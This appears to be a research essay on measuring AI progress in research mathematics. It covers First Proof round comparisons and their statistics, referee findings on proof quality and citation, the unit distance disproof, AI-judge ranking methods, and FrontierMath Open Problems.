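Humanize was the first system in the test to use an open-weight model, which anyone can download and run. The model was Kimi K3, from the Chinese company Moonshot AI. The solutions Humanize submitted all contained major errors and cost about $2,000 in total. Astra beat Humanize 7–0 (p = 0.016), so even ten problems were enough to establish that Humanize was weaker.

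The size of the gap is less clear. First Proof concludes that open-weight models are much further behind on research mathematics than the roughly four months Epoch AI measured across general benchmarks in May 2026. The reviewers found Humanize generally less capable than GPT-5.2 Pro, the leading model of December 2025, which suggests a lag of at least ten months. But they formed this impression by reading Humanize's solutions, as GPT-5.2 Pro did not attempt the October problems. A score of zero is also a poor measure of the gap, because a system that solves such problems 26% of the time would still miss all ten in about one batch out of twenty.

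The comparison also involved one open-weight model, Kimi K3, in one harness. It might have done better with a different harness or none, as Astra did compared with MerLean. Jiang and colleagues list only Astra, ProofCouncil and MerLean as having web search switched on, and a system without it cannot look up related results. In OpenProblemBench, where AI models did the grading, Kimi K3 came only slightly behind GPT-5.6 Sol. Either the gap is mainly between Astra and everything earlier, or human referees found errors that the AI judges overlooked. To find out, referees would have to grade GPT-5.6 Sol and Kimi K3 on the same problems.

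### What a rise from five to seven shows

OpenAI's June model solved five of ten problems, and its October model solved seven of ten different problems. The sign test doesn't apply because the models had no problems in common, but Fisher's exact test can compare their success rates. If the 12 successes had fallen at random among the 20 problems, they would have split evenly between the rounds 35% of the time. Every other split is at least as uneven as five and seven, so p = 0.65.

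The rise could therefore be due to luck alone. Even a score of nine in October would have given p = 0.14, and only a perfect ten would have brought p below 0.05. ProofCouncil's rise from six to nine gives p = 0.30, or 0.58 if it gets credit for problem 6. With 60 problems in each round, a rise from 50% to 70% would give p ≈ 0.04.

The cost fell too much for the choice of problems to explain it. Astra cost an average of $3.60 per problem, less than half of what ChatGPT 5.5 Pro cost on its cheapest June problem. The lower cost doesn't show that Astra is better at mathematics, and part of the saving may arise because OpenAI entered the Pro version of its model in June but the standard version of Astra, at maximum effort, in October. Astra Pro existed, since ProofCouncil used it, and OpenAI might have scored higher in October if it had entered that version.

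Even with a larger sample, the two scores would be comparable only if the June and October problems were equally difficult for AI. In the logistic model with a discrimination of 1, raising the success rate from 50% to 70% takes 0.85 more units of ability. If the October problems were 0.85 units easier, a model no more able than the earlier one would have scored seven, but if they were that much harder, Astra's true gain was twice as large as it seems.

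The June problems may have been harder than those in February. The limit on human proofs rose from eight pages to twelve, which let in problems with longer arguments, although length is only a rough guide to difficulty. Screening may have had a larger effect. The February organizers tested candidate problems on GPT-5.2 Pro and Gemini 3.0 Deep Think, and by June the contributors were using newer models. Abouzaid and colleagues expected to choose the October problems in much the same way. If contributors screened them with the models available in late summer, the remaining problems would tend to be harder for AI than those in June.

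Screening also makes the score a measure of improvement over the models used for screening. GPT-5.5 solved none of the ten June problems in half an hour, and its Pro version then solved five with a longer time limit. The score of five therefore reflects what the Pro version and the extra time added. If testers always screened with models about one generation behind the ones they tested, scores could stay the same for years while the models improved rapidly.

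The new scoring could shift the comparison in either direction. An average of 0.5 across two or three referees is a different threshold from an editorial board's decision that a proof needs only minor revisions, so a borderline proof might pass one and fail the other. Because scores can be negative, systems also have a reason to withhold uncertain proofs, which lowers the number of correct solutions.

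ProofCouncil's scores are even harder to interpret because almost everything inside the harness changed. In June it used GPT-5.5 Pro as both author and critic. In October it used GPT-6 Astra Pro, Claude Fable 5.1 and other models, and its total cost was about 40% lower. Its gain might come from the newer models, from improvements to the harness or from easier problems. To separate the first two, someone would have to run the June version of the harness with the October models.

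### Ways to make rounds comparable

The most direct remedy is to give an old model the new problems. The October problems were unpublished, so GPT-5.5 Pro could not have seen their solutions either. Suppose it had solved three of them, compared with five in June. Taken at face value, that result would mean the October problems were 0.85 units harder and Astra's lead was 1.7 units instead of 0.85. If GPT-5.5 Pro had solved seven, the apparent gain would vanish. The sign test would also apply, because both models would have attempted the same ten problems.

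First Proof has not done this in its official rounds, and none of the June systems competed again unchanged. Judging by the June bill, running GPT-5.5 Pro would have cost a little over $100, but the referees would have had ten more solutions to read. Their time is scarcer than computing, since they met for two days in June to grade 39 solutions.

Testers can also give new systems the old problems, as Jiang and colleagues did with their own harness, Ansatz. According to its own AI verifier, Ansatz fully solved nine problems in each of the June and October sets, eight on the first pass and a ninth after an extended search. The equal scores are only weak evidence that the two sets were about equally hard, because Ansatz used a different team of AI agents for each set and its ability may have changed. The June solutions were also public by then, so any of its models that had seen them in training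 could have had an advantage, although Ansatz itself worked offline.

No expert has graded those solutions, and AI verdicts depend heavily on how the checking works. When Jiang and colleagues let Ansatz's agents check their own claims, the agents rejected 3 of 831. A fresh verifier then rejected 20 of the 206 accepted claims it reexamined. Jiang and colleagues warn that their results cannot be ranked against the refereed scores. The nine October problems that Ansatz solved, by its own assessment, are the same nine that referees judged ProofCouncil to have solved, which is some reason to trust the AI verdicts.

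Examination boards put some of the same secret questions in successive exams. These anchor questions show whether a rise in scores comes from better candidates or an easier exam. First Proof could hold back three or four problems from each round and reuse them in the next. It has reused none so far because it publishes every problem with the results.

Anchors would be difficult to keep secret. When a company's model attempts a problem, the problem reaches the company's servers. The contributors couldn't use ChatGPT 5.5 Pro for screening because it was available only on terms that allowed a record to be kept. Many of the problems also come from papers that their contributors want to publish soon. A handful of anchors would also give only a rough estimate. With four anchors, even a 4–0 result between an old model and a new one gives p = 0.125.

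Difficulty could be estimated more easily from the time that mathematicians needed to solve the problems. Before the test, First Proof asked the June contributors to describe how difficult their problems were, for example by how long they took to solve. It has not used these descriptions to adjust scores. The table compares six of them with the results.

| June problem | Human effort, according to the contributors | Systems that solved it |
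|---|---|---|
| 7, combinatorial topology | About 3 to 4 hours | 4 of 4 |
| 1, computability theory | Several days | 3 of 4 |
| 4, metric geometry | A third of one person's time for about two weeks | 0 of 4 |
| 10, von Neumann algebras | Two to three weeks for a strong graduate student | 0 of 4 |
| 5, stochastic equations | Four to five weeks | 1 of 4 |
| 6, lattice theory | Four to five months | 2 of 3 |

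Every system solved the problem that took humans the least time, but otherwise human time was a poor predictor of which problems the systems solved. Problem 4 took the equivalent of a few full days, and no system made substantial progress on it. Problem 6 took two mathematicians months, yet two systems solved it, both receiving the highest grade. The time estimates also aren't all measured the same way. Some cover the whole history of a project, including false starts, while the one for problem 10 is a guess about someone else's time.

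Difficulty also depends on what the solver already knows. Problem 2 was a variant of a conjecture about paper Möbius bands that Richard Schwartz had proved after about four years of intermittent work. Schwartz expected that a good graduate student who knew the earlier proof could solve the variant fairly quickly, but that someone who didn't might need years. Three systems solved the variant by adapting the published proof. Lauren Williams, one of the organizers, told Castelvecchi that the unsolved problems were not necessarily harder than the others but tended to be further from anything in the literature. An adjustment for difficulty would therefore need to account for a problem's distance from the literature as well as the time a human would take to solve it.

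Contributors could instead predict how AI will do. The contributors of problem 8 gave a sufficiently advanced system a 40 to 50% chance of producing a clear and correct proof. All four systems failed, although one came close enough for the referees to recommend major revisions. Such forecasts would need checking over many problems before anyone could use them to adjust scores.

### How close the format is to its ceiling

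Between them, the systems solved all ten October problems, compared with seven of the ten in June. No single system solved all ten, but the October problems leave little room to measure further improvement. A model with a perfect score would solve only one problem that ProofCouncil missed and three that Astra missed. A 3–0 result against Astra gives p = 0.25, so no future model could show a significant improvement over Astra on these problems, even if contamination were no concern.

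This is partly because the batch is so small. The smallest significant result is 6–0, meaning six problems that only one model solved and none that only the other solved. ChatGPT 5.5 Pro had failed on only five problems in June, so even a perfect successor could have reached only 5–0. With ten problems per round, the test can reliably compare the best public models only if the problems are hard enough that the weaker model fails most of them.

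First Proof can make each new batch harder because it starts from new problems each time. It could accept longer proofs, screen with stronger models or look for problems far from published work. But longer proofs take more of the referees' time, and a harder batch makes scores harder to compare with earlier scores unless an older model also attempts it. Referees also score exposition and attribution, where even the best systems have room to improve.

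The next round is due in the first half of January 2027. Because the gap between the leading closed systems and the open-weight ones was so large in October, First Proof plans to test the two groups separately and find out how the open-weight systems fail. If the groups receive different problems, their scores will not directly show whether the gap has narrowed.

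## What the proofs show beyond whether they are correct

All four systems in First Proof's June round solved problem 7, so it did not separate their scores. The problem was to determine whether a shape built from cells according to a certain rule can always shrink continuously to a point, and each system found a counterexample. The referees, whose comments Abouzaid and colleagues published, still preferred some proofs to others. ProofCouncil showed that the shape in its counterexample is a sphere, a stronger result than the other systems proved, and one referee found its proof the most like a mathematician's. The UCLA harness's proof was correct but far too long, and it used the word "admissible" throughout without defining it. Comments like these can help readers compare models that solve the same problems.

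### How two correct proofs can differ

| Feature | What it records | How to assess it |
|---|---|---|
| Proof or counterexample | Whether the model established the statement or refuted it | Read the result |
| Cost | The money, tokens or time spent | Read the logs |
| Attribution | Whether the proof credits the work it uses | A program can check that a cited paper exists, but noticing a missing one takes an expert |
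| Closeness to published work | How much of the argument is already in print | Software can find shared wording, experts shared ideas |
| Fidelity | Whether the proof answers the question the proposer meant | Ask the proposer, or an expert |
| Completeness at the hard steps | Whether the proof justifies the difficult steps or leaves them to the reader | Lean can check a formal proof, an expert an ordinary one |
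| Writing | How easily a mathematician can follow the proof | Ask several expert readers |
| Novelty | Whether the main idea is new | Ask experts, perhaps again some years later |

The first two are easy to record but reveal little on their own. A counterexample may be a major discovery or one of the first objects a specialist would try. Assessing most of the others requires people who know the field.

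### What First Proof's referees found

In June, a correct proof passed even if it was badly written or cited its sources poorly, so most of the referees' comments had no effect on the scores. The referees found arguments that differed from the human solution on problems 3, 5 and 9.

Problem 5 impressed them most. The question is whether a randomly fluctuating string that gets a sharp push wherever its height is zero can settle into more than one long-run statistical pattern. The contributors proved that it cannot. They used newer methods because they had thought the push too irregular for the classical ones, including one based on Girsanov's theorem. ProofCouncil first proved an estimate that controls the push, which allowed it to use a classical argument with Girsanov's theorem. This argument gave a somewhat stronger intermediate result than the human proof.

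Problem 9 was to find objects whose number equals certain algebraic coefficients. Three systems gave correct answers, each different from the others and from the contributors'. The referees thought the best of them was simpler than the contributors' answer but a little contrived. On problem 3, ProofCouncil proved an apparently new family of cases. It did not identify its main tool as an instance of a well-known conjecture, although published work on that conjecture would also have given it the contributors' result.

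The contributors described their own methods before the test, which gives a fixed standard for judging novelty. Schwartz, who set problem 2, wrote that a correct solution unlike his own would leave him "wildly impressed." All three correct solutions adapted his published proof, though one explicit construction in ProofCouncil's surprised the referees.

The tendency to explain routine steps at length and rush the hard ones was clearest in the failures. On problem 5, ChatGPT 5.5 Pro correctly identified the key point of the proof, but then applied a theorem that holds "almost everywhere" as if it held everywhere. The referees noted that a non-expert would have trouble finding this error. On problem 4, it deduced the answer in a few lines from a theorem it attributed to an earlier paper by Larry Guth, who contributed the problem. Guth's paper contains no such theorem, and the supposed theorem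 was essentially the problem itself. The two other systems that failed problem 5 admitted that their proofs had gaps. All three failures on problem 5 count the same in the score, but a mathematician could more safely build on the two proofs with acknowledged gaps.

Attribution was poor even in correct proofs. ProofCouncil's solution to problem 2 adapted parts of Schwartz's paper line by line, down to the labels B, T, D and H, without citing it. The referees thought a journal would probably have immediately rejected a human's paper for this. On problem 1, two of the correct solutions did not mention earlier work that used similar arguments.

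First Proof reports that the October referees judged the citations adequate in four of GPT-6 Astra's ten solutions and seven of ProofCouncil's, and concludes that the leading models cite the literature substantially better than before. For OpenAI's models, the counts alone are weak evidence of this. Referees had flagged citation problems in at least eight of ChatGPT 5.5 Pro's ten June solutions, so the number without such problems rose from at most two in June to four in October (Fisher's exact test, p = 0.63), and the two rounds used different criteria. ProofCouncil uses Astra as a base model, so the difference between their counts suggests that citation quality depends partly on the harness.

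The writing remained weak, and about a third of ProofCouncil's October solutions received a negative average score for exposition. In the June reports, referees disliked the lack of figures in geometry and topology solutions. One referee wrote that a correct solution to problem 6 followed the human strategy "with the conceptual underpinnings stripped out," which makes even a correct proof harder to learn from.

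The October referees also used the character of Humanize's failed solutions to estimate the system's generation, and placed it below GPT-5.2 Pro. First Proof could test this impression by running several older models on the same problems and mixing their unlabeled solutions with the new ones. If referees can put the older models in the right order, their placement of a new one deserves more trust.

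### Two hundred random conjectures

Experts chose the problems in First Proof. Jenne and colleagues instead drew 200 conjectures at random, one per paper, to see what models do with conjectures that nobody had picked for a test. They ran three passes with successively stronger models, and only the conjectures that a model reported as unresolved went on to the next pass.

| | First pass | Second pass | Third pass |
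|---|---|---|---|
| Model | GPT-5.6 Sol | GPT-5.6 Sol Pro | GPT-6 Astra Pro |
| Conjectures attempted | 200 | 118 | 92 |
| Counterexamples | 49 | 15 | 6 |
| Proofs | 33 | 11 | 11 |
| Still unresolved | 118 | 92 | 75 |
| Median cost per conjecture | $0.97 | $0.41 | $1.71 |

The models proposed 70 counterexamples and 55 proofs. A fresh copy of the model that wrote each solution then reviewed it, and 84% passed. No expert checked the solutions, so they are only candidates, and Jenne and colleagues warn against reading the figures as rates of newly solved problems.

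They also had the reviewing model rate each counterexample's novelty on a four-class scale. An off-the-shelf example is on a specialist's standard list of things to try. A standard construction comes from such examples by routine methods. A nontrivial modification uses known ingredients but requires a non-obvious choice, and a genuinely novel example cannot be reduced to known ingredients. In each of the first two passes, the model rated about 60% of the accepted counterexamples as off-the-shelf and the rest as standard constructions. In the third pass, it rated five of the six as nontrivial modifications and none as genuinely novel.

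Many of the refutations in the first two passes seem to rely on a misstatement in the conjecture. Some counterexamples in combinatorics were as simple as a ring of five points, which the proposer would surely have tried if the conjecture had been meant to cover it. The models often added a paragraph explaining that the counterexample refuted the conjecture exactly as stated, and sometimes listed changes to the wording that would rescue it. One reviewer wrote that a refutation exploited a missing hypothesis and left the intended geometric conjecture untouched. The models had the full paper in the first pass, but authors do not always write down assumptions that everyone in their field makes.

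Some of the proofs were close to published work. Nine concerned conjectures that someone had already settled in a revision of the source paper or in a later paper, although in three of these the model also gave an independent argument. Other proofs followed quickly from known theorems. Jenne and colleagues also counted the definitions that each response introduced, since a new concept can be a sign of a new idea. They found none in 340 of 410 responses, and none in 10 of Astra Pro's 11 proofs.

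It is tempting to conclude that Astra Pro finds more original counterexamples than GPT-5.6 Sol. The contrast is too large to be luck, since the reviewers found five nontrivial modifications among six counterexamples in the third pass and none among about fifty in the first two. But Jenne and colleagues did not set out to compare the models, and their design gives several other explanations:

- **Selection.** The earlier passes removed every conjecture that a simple counterexample could refute, or at least those whose counterexample the models had found. If GPT-5.6 Sol had made the third pass, any counterexamples it found would probably have been less routine too.
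- **Earlier attempts.** Astra Pro received the notes from both earlier passes, and 7 of its 11 proofs built on them.
- **Different conditions.** The first pass allowed web search and supplied the whole paper. The later ones had no search and only an extract, and their instructions pushed the model harder to keep trying.
- **A different reviewer.** Because each model's solutions went to a copy of the same model, the standard for novelty may have changed along with the solver.

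We also can't tell from this design how many of the conjectures Astra Pro can resolve. It resolved 18% of those it attempted, against 41% for GPT-5.6 Sol, but it was never given the 108 that the earlier passes had resolved. A fair comparison would give both models all 200 conjectures from scratch, under the same instructions, and have one reviewer judge all the solutions without knowing which model produced them. At the third pass's median price, the Astra Pro runs would cost roughly $340.

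### The unit distance disproof

The most closely studied AI proof of 2026 refutes the unit distance conjecture. Erdős asked how many pairs among n points in the plane can be exactly one unit apart. A square grid with unit spacing gives about 2n pairs. In 1946 he showed that a suitably rescaled grid gives n^(1 + C/log log n), where C is a constant. The term C/log log n shrinks toward zero as n grows, and Erdős conjectured that no arrangement does essentially better. OpenAI (2026) announced in May that an internal model had found arrangements with at least n^(1 + δ) pairs for infinitely many n, where δ is a fixed positive number.

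To get many pairs of points one unit apart, we need a set of points and many steps of length one, chosen so that a step from one point usually lands on another. Erdős's grid gets its steps from the Gaussian integers, the numbers a + bi where a and b are whole numbers and i is the square root of −1. In the Gaussian integers, the prime 5 factors as (2 + i)(2 − i), and dividing the first factor by the second gives (3 + 4i)/5, which has length one. Using more primes gives more steps, but the number of steps grows too slowly to raise the exponent by a fixed amount.

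OpenAI's model replaced the Gaussian integers with an endless sequence of larger number systems, called number fields. Alon, Bloom and colleagues (2026), in *Remarks on the disproof of the unit distance conjecture*, give a simplified version of its argument, which runs roughly as follows:

1. Take a number field in which each number has f coordinates, every one of them a point in the plane. Choose a kind of field in which a number that has length one in one coordinate has length one in all of them.
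2. Pick a prime that splits into f pairs of factors in this field. The ways of combining factors from the different pairs multiply, so their number grows exponentially with f. Not every combination yields a step of length one, but enough of them do to give at least u^f steps for some fixed u.
3. Collect all the numbers with a certain denominator whose coordinates lie within a distance R of the origin. There are about C^f of these, where C is now a different constant. About c^f of them are at least one unit from the edge in every coordinate, so each step from one of those leads to another number in the collection.
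4. Keep only one coordinate of each number. The result is a set of C^f points in the plane, with at least half of (cu)^f pairs one unit apart.

If n = C^f, the number of pairs is at least half of n^(log(cu)/log C). This exponent is greater than 1 whenever cu is greater than C, and it stays the same as f grows. The remaining step is to find fields with larger and larger f but the same c, C and u, which number theorists have known how to construct since the 1960s.

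Most of the ingredients were old. Ellenberg and Venkatesh had combined prime factors in a similar way in 2007, for a different purpose, and others had used the same sequences of fields to design error-correcting codes and to pack spheres. Alon and colleagues identify the new ingredient as letting f grow without limit, whereas earlier work had counted numbers of length one in a fixed field. The idea of looking for counterexamples in number fields was not entirely new either, but most experts probably believed the conjecture and so had little reason to pursue it. The model wrote "Number fields deserve a closer look" in its reasoning.

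The mathematicians also improved on the model's proof, which used many primes once each and needed a delicate balance to work. After reading the proof, Will Sawin, one of the nine mathematicians behind the companion paper, saw that using a single prime repeatedly is enough. In this simplified version, the exponent exceeds 1 by only about 6 × 10⁻³⁸, which still refutes the conjecture. Sawin obtained an excess of 0.014 in *An explicit lower bound for the unit distance problem* (2026). The published proof can't be used to judge the model's writing, because people revised the exposition with Codex, OpenAI's coding agent.

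Noga Alon called the result an outstanding achievement and found the answer surprising. Timothy Gowers called it "a milestone in AI mathematics," and Arul Shankar thought it showed that models can have "original ingenious ideas." OpenAI selected these remarks for its announcement, but all three mathematicians also coauthored the companion paper. Thomas Bloom was more measured. He asks whether an AI proof has taught mathematicians something new about the problem, and his answer here was "a moderated yes," because number theory turned out to have more to contribute to such questions than people had suspected.

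### GPT-6 Astra's Erdős solutions

When Bloom chose the conjectures for *FrontierMath Erdős*, he expected that a solution to any of them would very probably contain important new ideas. He allowed that some might have surprisingly simple solutions, and problem 74 may be one of these. It concerns coloring the points of an infinite graph so that linked points have different colors. Suppose every finite part of the graph needs only two colors once a few links are removed, where the number removed may grow with the size of the part, but as slowly as one likes. Erdős asked whether the whole graph could still need infinitely many colors. Astra proved that if the number of removed links grows slowly enough, finitely many colors are always enough. Its argument is elementary and very different in character from the unit distance disproof, but an elementary argument can still be original, and nobody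 had found this one before.

Problem 1 is about sets of whole numbers in which no two different selections have the same sum. The set 1, 2, 4, 8 has this property, and so does 3, 5, 6, 7, whose largest member is smaller. Starting at 1 and doubling gives n such numbers, the largest of which is 2^(n−1). Erdős conjectured that no set of n numbers could make the largest member smaller than this by more than a constant factor. Astra's disproof builds a sequence of matrices. Unlike the ring of five points, this construction would not appear in any list of standard examples.

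Astra's repeated solutions to problems 74 and 126 used several distinct arguments, so it is less likely that the model was reproducing one partly memorized proof. The variety may also mean that the problems were easier than their reputation, because a problem with several accessible proofs gives a solver more chances. Testers could check this by looking at other models' failed attempts. If those attempts nearly complete one of Astra's arguments, the previous generation could probably have solved the problem too.

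### Comparing answers that are all correct

Judgments of quality could be most useful for saturated benchmarks. Astra and Claude Fable 5 both solved at least 36 of the 41 private problems in FrontierMath's Tier 4, and the sign test excludes all of these. If a judge could say which of two correct solutions is better, the test could use these problems too. A model whose solutions the judge preferred on nine of ten problems would have a significant lead (p = 0.021), but in quality rather than in problems solved.

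*Evaluating Model Capabilities After Benchmark Saturation* (2026) tries out a related method on past models. Its aim is to predict how well a new model does on hard problems from the way it solves easy ones. The procedure has four steps:

1. Take seven or eight models from the previous half-year, whose abilities on the scale of item response theory are known, as references.
2. Select problems that the three strongest reference models all solved.
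3. Show a language model two correct transcripts for the same problem, including any visible reasoning, and ask which came from the more capable model. Repeat with the order reversed, because judges may favor a position.
4. Convert the judge's preferences into an estimate of the new model's ability.

If the judge prefers the new model to a reference model in w of n comparisons, the log odds are ℓ = log((w + 1)/(n − w + 1)). The new model's estimated ability is then θ + ℓ/k, where θ is the reference model's ability and k measures how sensitive the judge is to differences in ability. The researchers found k by having the judge compare reference models with each other. For example, if k is 2 and the judge prefers the new model in 30 of 40 comparisons, ℓ is about 1.04 and the new model's estimated ability is about half a unit above the reference model's. The final estimate combines the results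 for all the references and benchmarks.

They compared these estimates with the models' measured ability on harder problems. As a baseline, they assigned every new model the average ability of the references, which is all one can do when every score is perfect. The table gives the mean squared error, so lower is better.

| | Baseline | Judge |
|---|---|---|
| Mathematics, science, coding and cybersecurity together, late 2025 and early 2026 | 1.37 | 0.26 |
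| Mathematics, early 2025 | 3.41 | 3.97 |
| Mathematics, late 2025 | 2.23 | 0.27 |
| Mathematics, early 2026 | 0.41 | 0.57 |

The overall result is impressive, but it comes mainly from coding and cybersecurity. In mathematics, the judge's advantage in the two most recent periods was not statistically significant, and in early 2026 the judge did worse than the baseline.

These figures measure errors in ability, not rank, but they suggest how well the method could order models. In late 2025 the typical error in mathematics was about 0.5 units (the square root of 0.27), while the eight models' abilities ranged from 0.16 to 1.64, so the method could probably tell the strongest from the weakest but not neighbors from each other. In early 2026 the typical error was about 0.75 units, and most of the eight models were closer together than that, between 1.03 and 1.68. The order could still be right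 if the judge's errors were similar in size and direction for all the models. More data would not necessarily help, because judging more problems made the early-2026 estimates worse, which suggests bias rather than noise.

The method was least reliable when models changed most between generations. In early 2025, reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before answering, had just appeared. The judge had been calibrated on models that did not work this way, and it underestimated the new models' mathematical ability by two to three units.

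The test also used mathematics problems with short answers, and it relied mostly on open-weight models, because the leading companies hide their models' reasoning. On coding tasks, the judge beat the baseline for all six closed models tested, even with their reasoning hidden. Nobody has shown that the judge could rank Astra and Fable 5 by their work on research mathematics.

### How far to trust these judgments

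AI judges may reward style instead of substance. In one example the researchers published, two models answered a physics question correctly and the judge preferred the fuller derivation, missing a mistake in it regardless of which answer came first. But style can't explain everything the judges detect. Predictions from measurable properties such as length, hedging and signs of checking had an overall error of 0.86, more than three times the judge's. Testers could reduce the influence of style by having a program rewrite all the proofs in one format before judging. They could also plant errors to see whether the judge catches them. First Proof has published its solutions and referee reports, so anyone can check how often an AI judge agrees with experts about which proof of the same problem is better.

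Expert referees differ in taste. One June referee considered ProofCouncil's solution to problem 1 essentially flawless, while another wanted revisions. On problem 8, the referees debated whether its proof needed major revisions or deserved rejection. These differences matter less when the same people read both models' proofs, because a harsh referee is harsh to both. Some questions hardly involve taste, such as whether the proof cites Schwartz or whether Guth's paper contains the quoted theorem. But one mathematician may care most about new ideas and another about clarity, so a single score for quality would depend on how testers weighted the two. Because October's scores for correctness, exposition and attribution are separate, readers can decide for themselves how to weight them.

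Novelty is harder to judge, because experts can change their minds about it. The Aletheia team's count of apparently new Erdős solutions fell from nine to five after a more thorough search of the literature. A proof can also come to seem more important. Before the end of May, Bloom, Sawin and two colleagues had released *The sum-product conjecture is false for real numbers* (2026), which cites the companion paper on unit distances. *Split primes and the Elekes-Rónyai problem* (2026) followed in June and *The Minkowski grid has robustly many repeated distances* (2026) in July. These papers are some evidence that mathematicians could build on the disproof, as Bloom had predicted, though a famous result attracts citations whatever its method.

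Testers who have to compare two models this month don't have time to wait and see whether a proof's idea turns up in an older paper. They can ask experts now whether the proof uses an idea missing from both the human solution and the published work the experts know. The answer may need correcting later, but if the same experts assess both models' proofs at the same time, an old paper they all overlooked will often reduce the novelty of both, so the comparison may still hold.

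## When a set at the limit of current ability is the better choice

Judging the quality of proofs takes experts and time, so most testers still look for problems that one model solves and another doesn't. Once the best models solve nearly every problem in the existing sets, testers naturally turn to problems those models can't solve yet. A difficulty-frontier benchmark is a set chosen so that the best current models solve few or none of its problems.

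### Frontier, hard, obscure and badly posed

Whether a set fits this definition depends on the date, the models, the harness, the budget and what counts as "few." If "few" means at most 10% for the best model, FrontierMath's Tier 4 was a frontier benchmark in July 2025, when the best score was about 5%, but no longer when GPT-5.4 Pro reached 38%. FrontierMath Erdős qualified in August 2026 because GPT-6 Astra solved only 3% of it at $300 per problem. OEIS Open did not, because Claude Opus 4.8 settled 30% of its conjectures, many of which were open mainly because few people had tried them.

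A model may be able to solve a problem that is hard for people. One of First Proof's June problems took two mathematicians months, and two AI systems solved it within a day.

Badly posed problems are the most misleading, because they produce the same low scores as hard ones. This happened on Tier 4 before the revision that Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tier 4 (v2)* describes. Testers therefore need evidence that a correct solution exists and that their checker would accept it. They can get some evidence by giving models a variant of the problem with a known solution.

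### FrontierMath: Open Problems

Epoch AI released a pilot version of FrontierMath: Open Problems in early 2026, with 14 problems that mathematicians had tried and failed to solve. By the end of July it had 50. Working mathematicians propose the problems, and an editorial board of Thomas Bloom, Daniel Litt and Dan Romik reviews them. Epoch AI's *About FrontierMath* defines four tiers by how much a solution would matter.

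| Tier | What a solution would mean | Example from the pilot |
|---|---|---|
| Moderately interesting | Two or more teams have worked on the problem, but it is no priority for a large research program | A graph that beats a bound on certain Ramsey numbers |
| Solid result | A strong researcher in the area would be happy with it as typical output | Surfaces of a certain kind with as many singular points as one likes |
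| Major advance | A typical number theorist, say, would learn the outline of the solution | A polynomial of degree 23 whose symmetries form the group M23 |
| Breakthrough | A typical mathematician in any area would want to know about it | An algorithm that decides whether letting a knot's string pass through itself once can untie it |

The tiers rank problems by significance, which is only loosely related to difficulty. In Epoch AI's *Editorial Board Commentary*, Bloom notes that mathematicians have often misjudged how hard a problem was until someone found a simple proof. A model could therefore make a major advance while many moderately interesting problems remain unsolved.

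Each problem has its own verifier. Some verifiers only check whether the submitted whole numbers satisfy an equation. When a problem asks for a construction that works for every whole number, the model submits an algorithm, and the verifier runs it on numbers that have no known construction and are too large for a brute-force search. Passing this test is strong evidence of a general solution, but not a proof.

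This method doesn't need referees or Lean, but it works only for questions with a concrete answer. Romik points out that a disproof of the Riemann hypothesis would meet the verifiability criteria but a proof would not, so Claude's proof of November 2026 could not have counted. Romik had expected AI's breakthroughs over the following year to be mostly counterexamples and rare objects.

Some of the problems may have no solution, or none small enough for the verifier to check. Epoch AI looked for problems that their contributors thought at least 80% likely to be solvable, but contributors who gave figures between 50 and 80% were often very unsure. If 10 to 40% of the 50 problems are unsolvable, as Epoch AI guesses, the highest possible score is between 30 and 45. Thirty solved problems could then be anywhere from two-thirds to all of the solvable ones. Litt concludes that "we'll never know when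 the benchmark is saturated."

One problem is to find a space that matches the four-dimensional sphere continuously but not smoothly, which would disprove the smooth Poincaré conjecture in four dimensions. Epoch AI included it because mathematicians had no consensus on whether such a space exists.

Epoch AI withdrew five problems between March and September 2026. It removed the knot problem (its pilot example of a breakthrough) and a problem about surfaces because their verifiers were unreliable. It removed a third because it was no longer confident that a small enough counterexample existed. It judged the other two not important enough, and AI has produced solutions to both. Epoch AI may well be right about their importance, but people look more closely at a problem once it is solved. If only solved problems are removed as unimportant, the record will understate what AI has done.

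The record also depends on how Epoch AI divides the credit. A team that used AI found the M23 polynomial, which the pilot had listed as a major advance. In August Epoch AI marked the problem as solved by humans, because it wasn't clear that the core ideas came from AI. In September it introduced the label "human + AI" for problems that AI was instrumental in solving but did not solve alone. Epoch AI advises anyone who needs a two-way split to count these as AI solutions. A solution like this one can therefore move from the human count to the AI count without any new mathematics. Epoch AI has also provisionally credited AI with a Hadamard matrix of order 668, a square grid of 1s and −1s in which any two rows agree in exactly half their places, though the report of that solution credited three humans and Claude.

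Epoch AI does not publish a solve rate for each model. Its overview, *About FrontierMath* (2026), says the set can provide something of a "denominator" for AI's contributions to mathematics. It does so for AI as a whole, but Epoch AI stopped displaying failed attempts in June, so readers can't calculate a denominator for any one model. Any company can buy the verifiers, but by the July launch only OpenAI had done so, and only OpenAI could therefore check its own models' answers without asking Epoch AI.

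### Ability and effort in the first solved problem

The first problem that Epoch AI announced as solved by AI concerns hypergraphs, which are collections of points together with some groups of those points. For any selection of the groups, we can count the points that lie in exactly one selected group. H(n) is the largest number of points a hypergraph can have if every point belongs to a group and this count never exceeds n. For example, with the groups {1, 2} and {1, 3}, the count never exceeds two, so H(2) is at least 3. The best known construction gave 43 points for n = 15. Will Brian and Paul Larson conjectured in 2019 that a better one existed, but they couldn't find it. To solve the problem, a model had to write a program that builds hypergraphs larger than the best known ones by a constant factor, with the improvement already present at n = 15.

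In March 2026 Kevin Barreto and Liam Price got a solution from GPT-5.4 Pro. Brian confirmed the solution and found that it removed an inefficiency in the old construction. *FrontierMath Ramsey Hypergraphs in Lean* now covers the result in about 6,300 lines. Epoch AI then ran six other models four times each in its own harness and reported the results in *A Ramsey-style Problem on Hypergraphs*.

| Model | Successful runs out of four |
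|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 2 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 2 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 1 |
| GPT-5.2 | 0 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 0 |
| Kimi K2.5 Thinking | 0 |

A list of first solutions would credit only OpenAI, although models from Google and Anthropic could solve the problem too. OpenAI's model came first at least partly because of which models people tried on which problems. In the harness runs, three models succeeded without anyone steering them. This largely answers a reader's comment under Epoch AI's *First AI solution on FrontierMath*, which compares the success to Clever Hans, a horse that seemed to do arithmetic but was responding to people's unconscious cues. On that view, Barreto and Price had merely hit on the right prompts.

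The runs also suggest that the newer models were better at this problem, since they succeeded in five of 12 runs and the older ones in none (Fisher's exact test, p = 0.04, if all the runs are independent). The evidence about any one pair is much weaker. GPT-5.4 succeeded twice and GPT-5.2 never did (p = 0.43). Opus 4.5 failed all four of its runs, but a model that solves the problem one time in four, as Opus 4.6 did, would also fail four times in a row 32% of the time, so Opus 4.5 may have been just as good.

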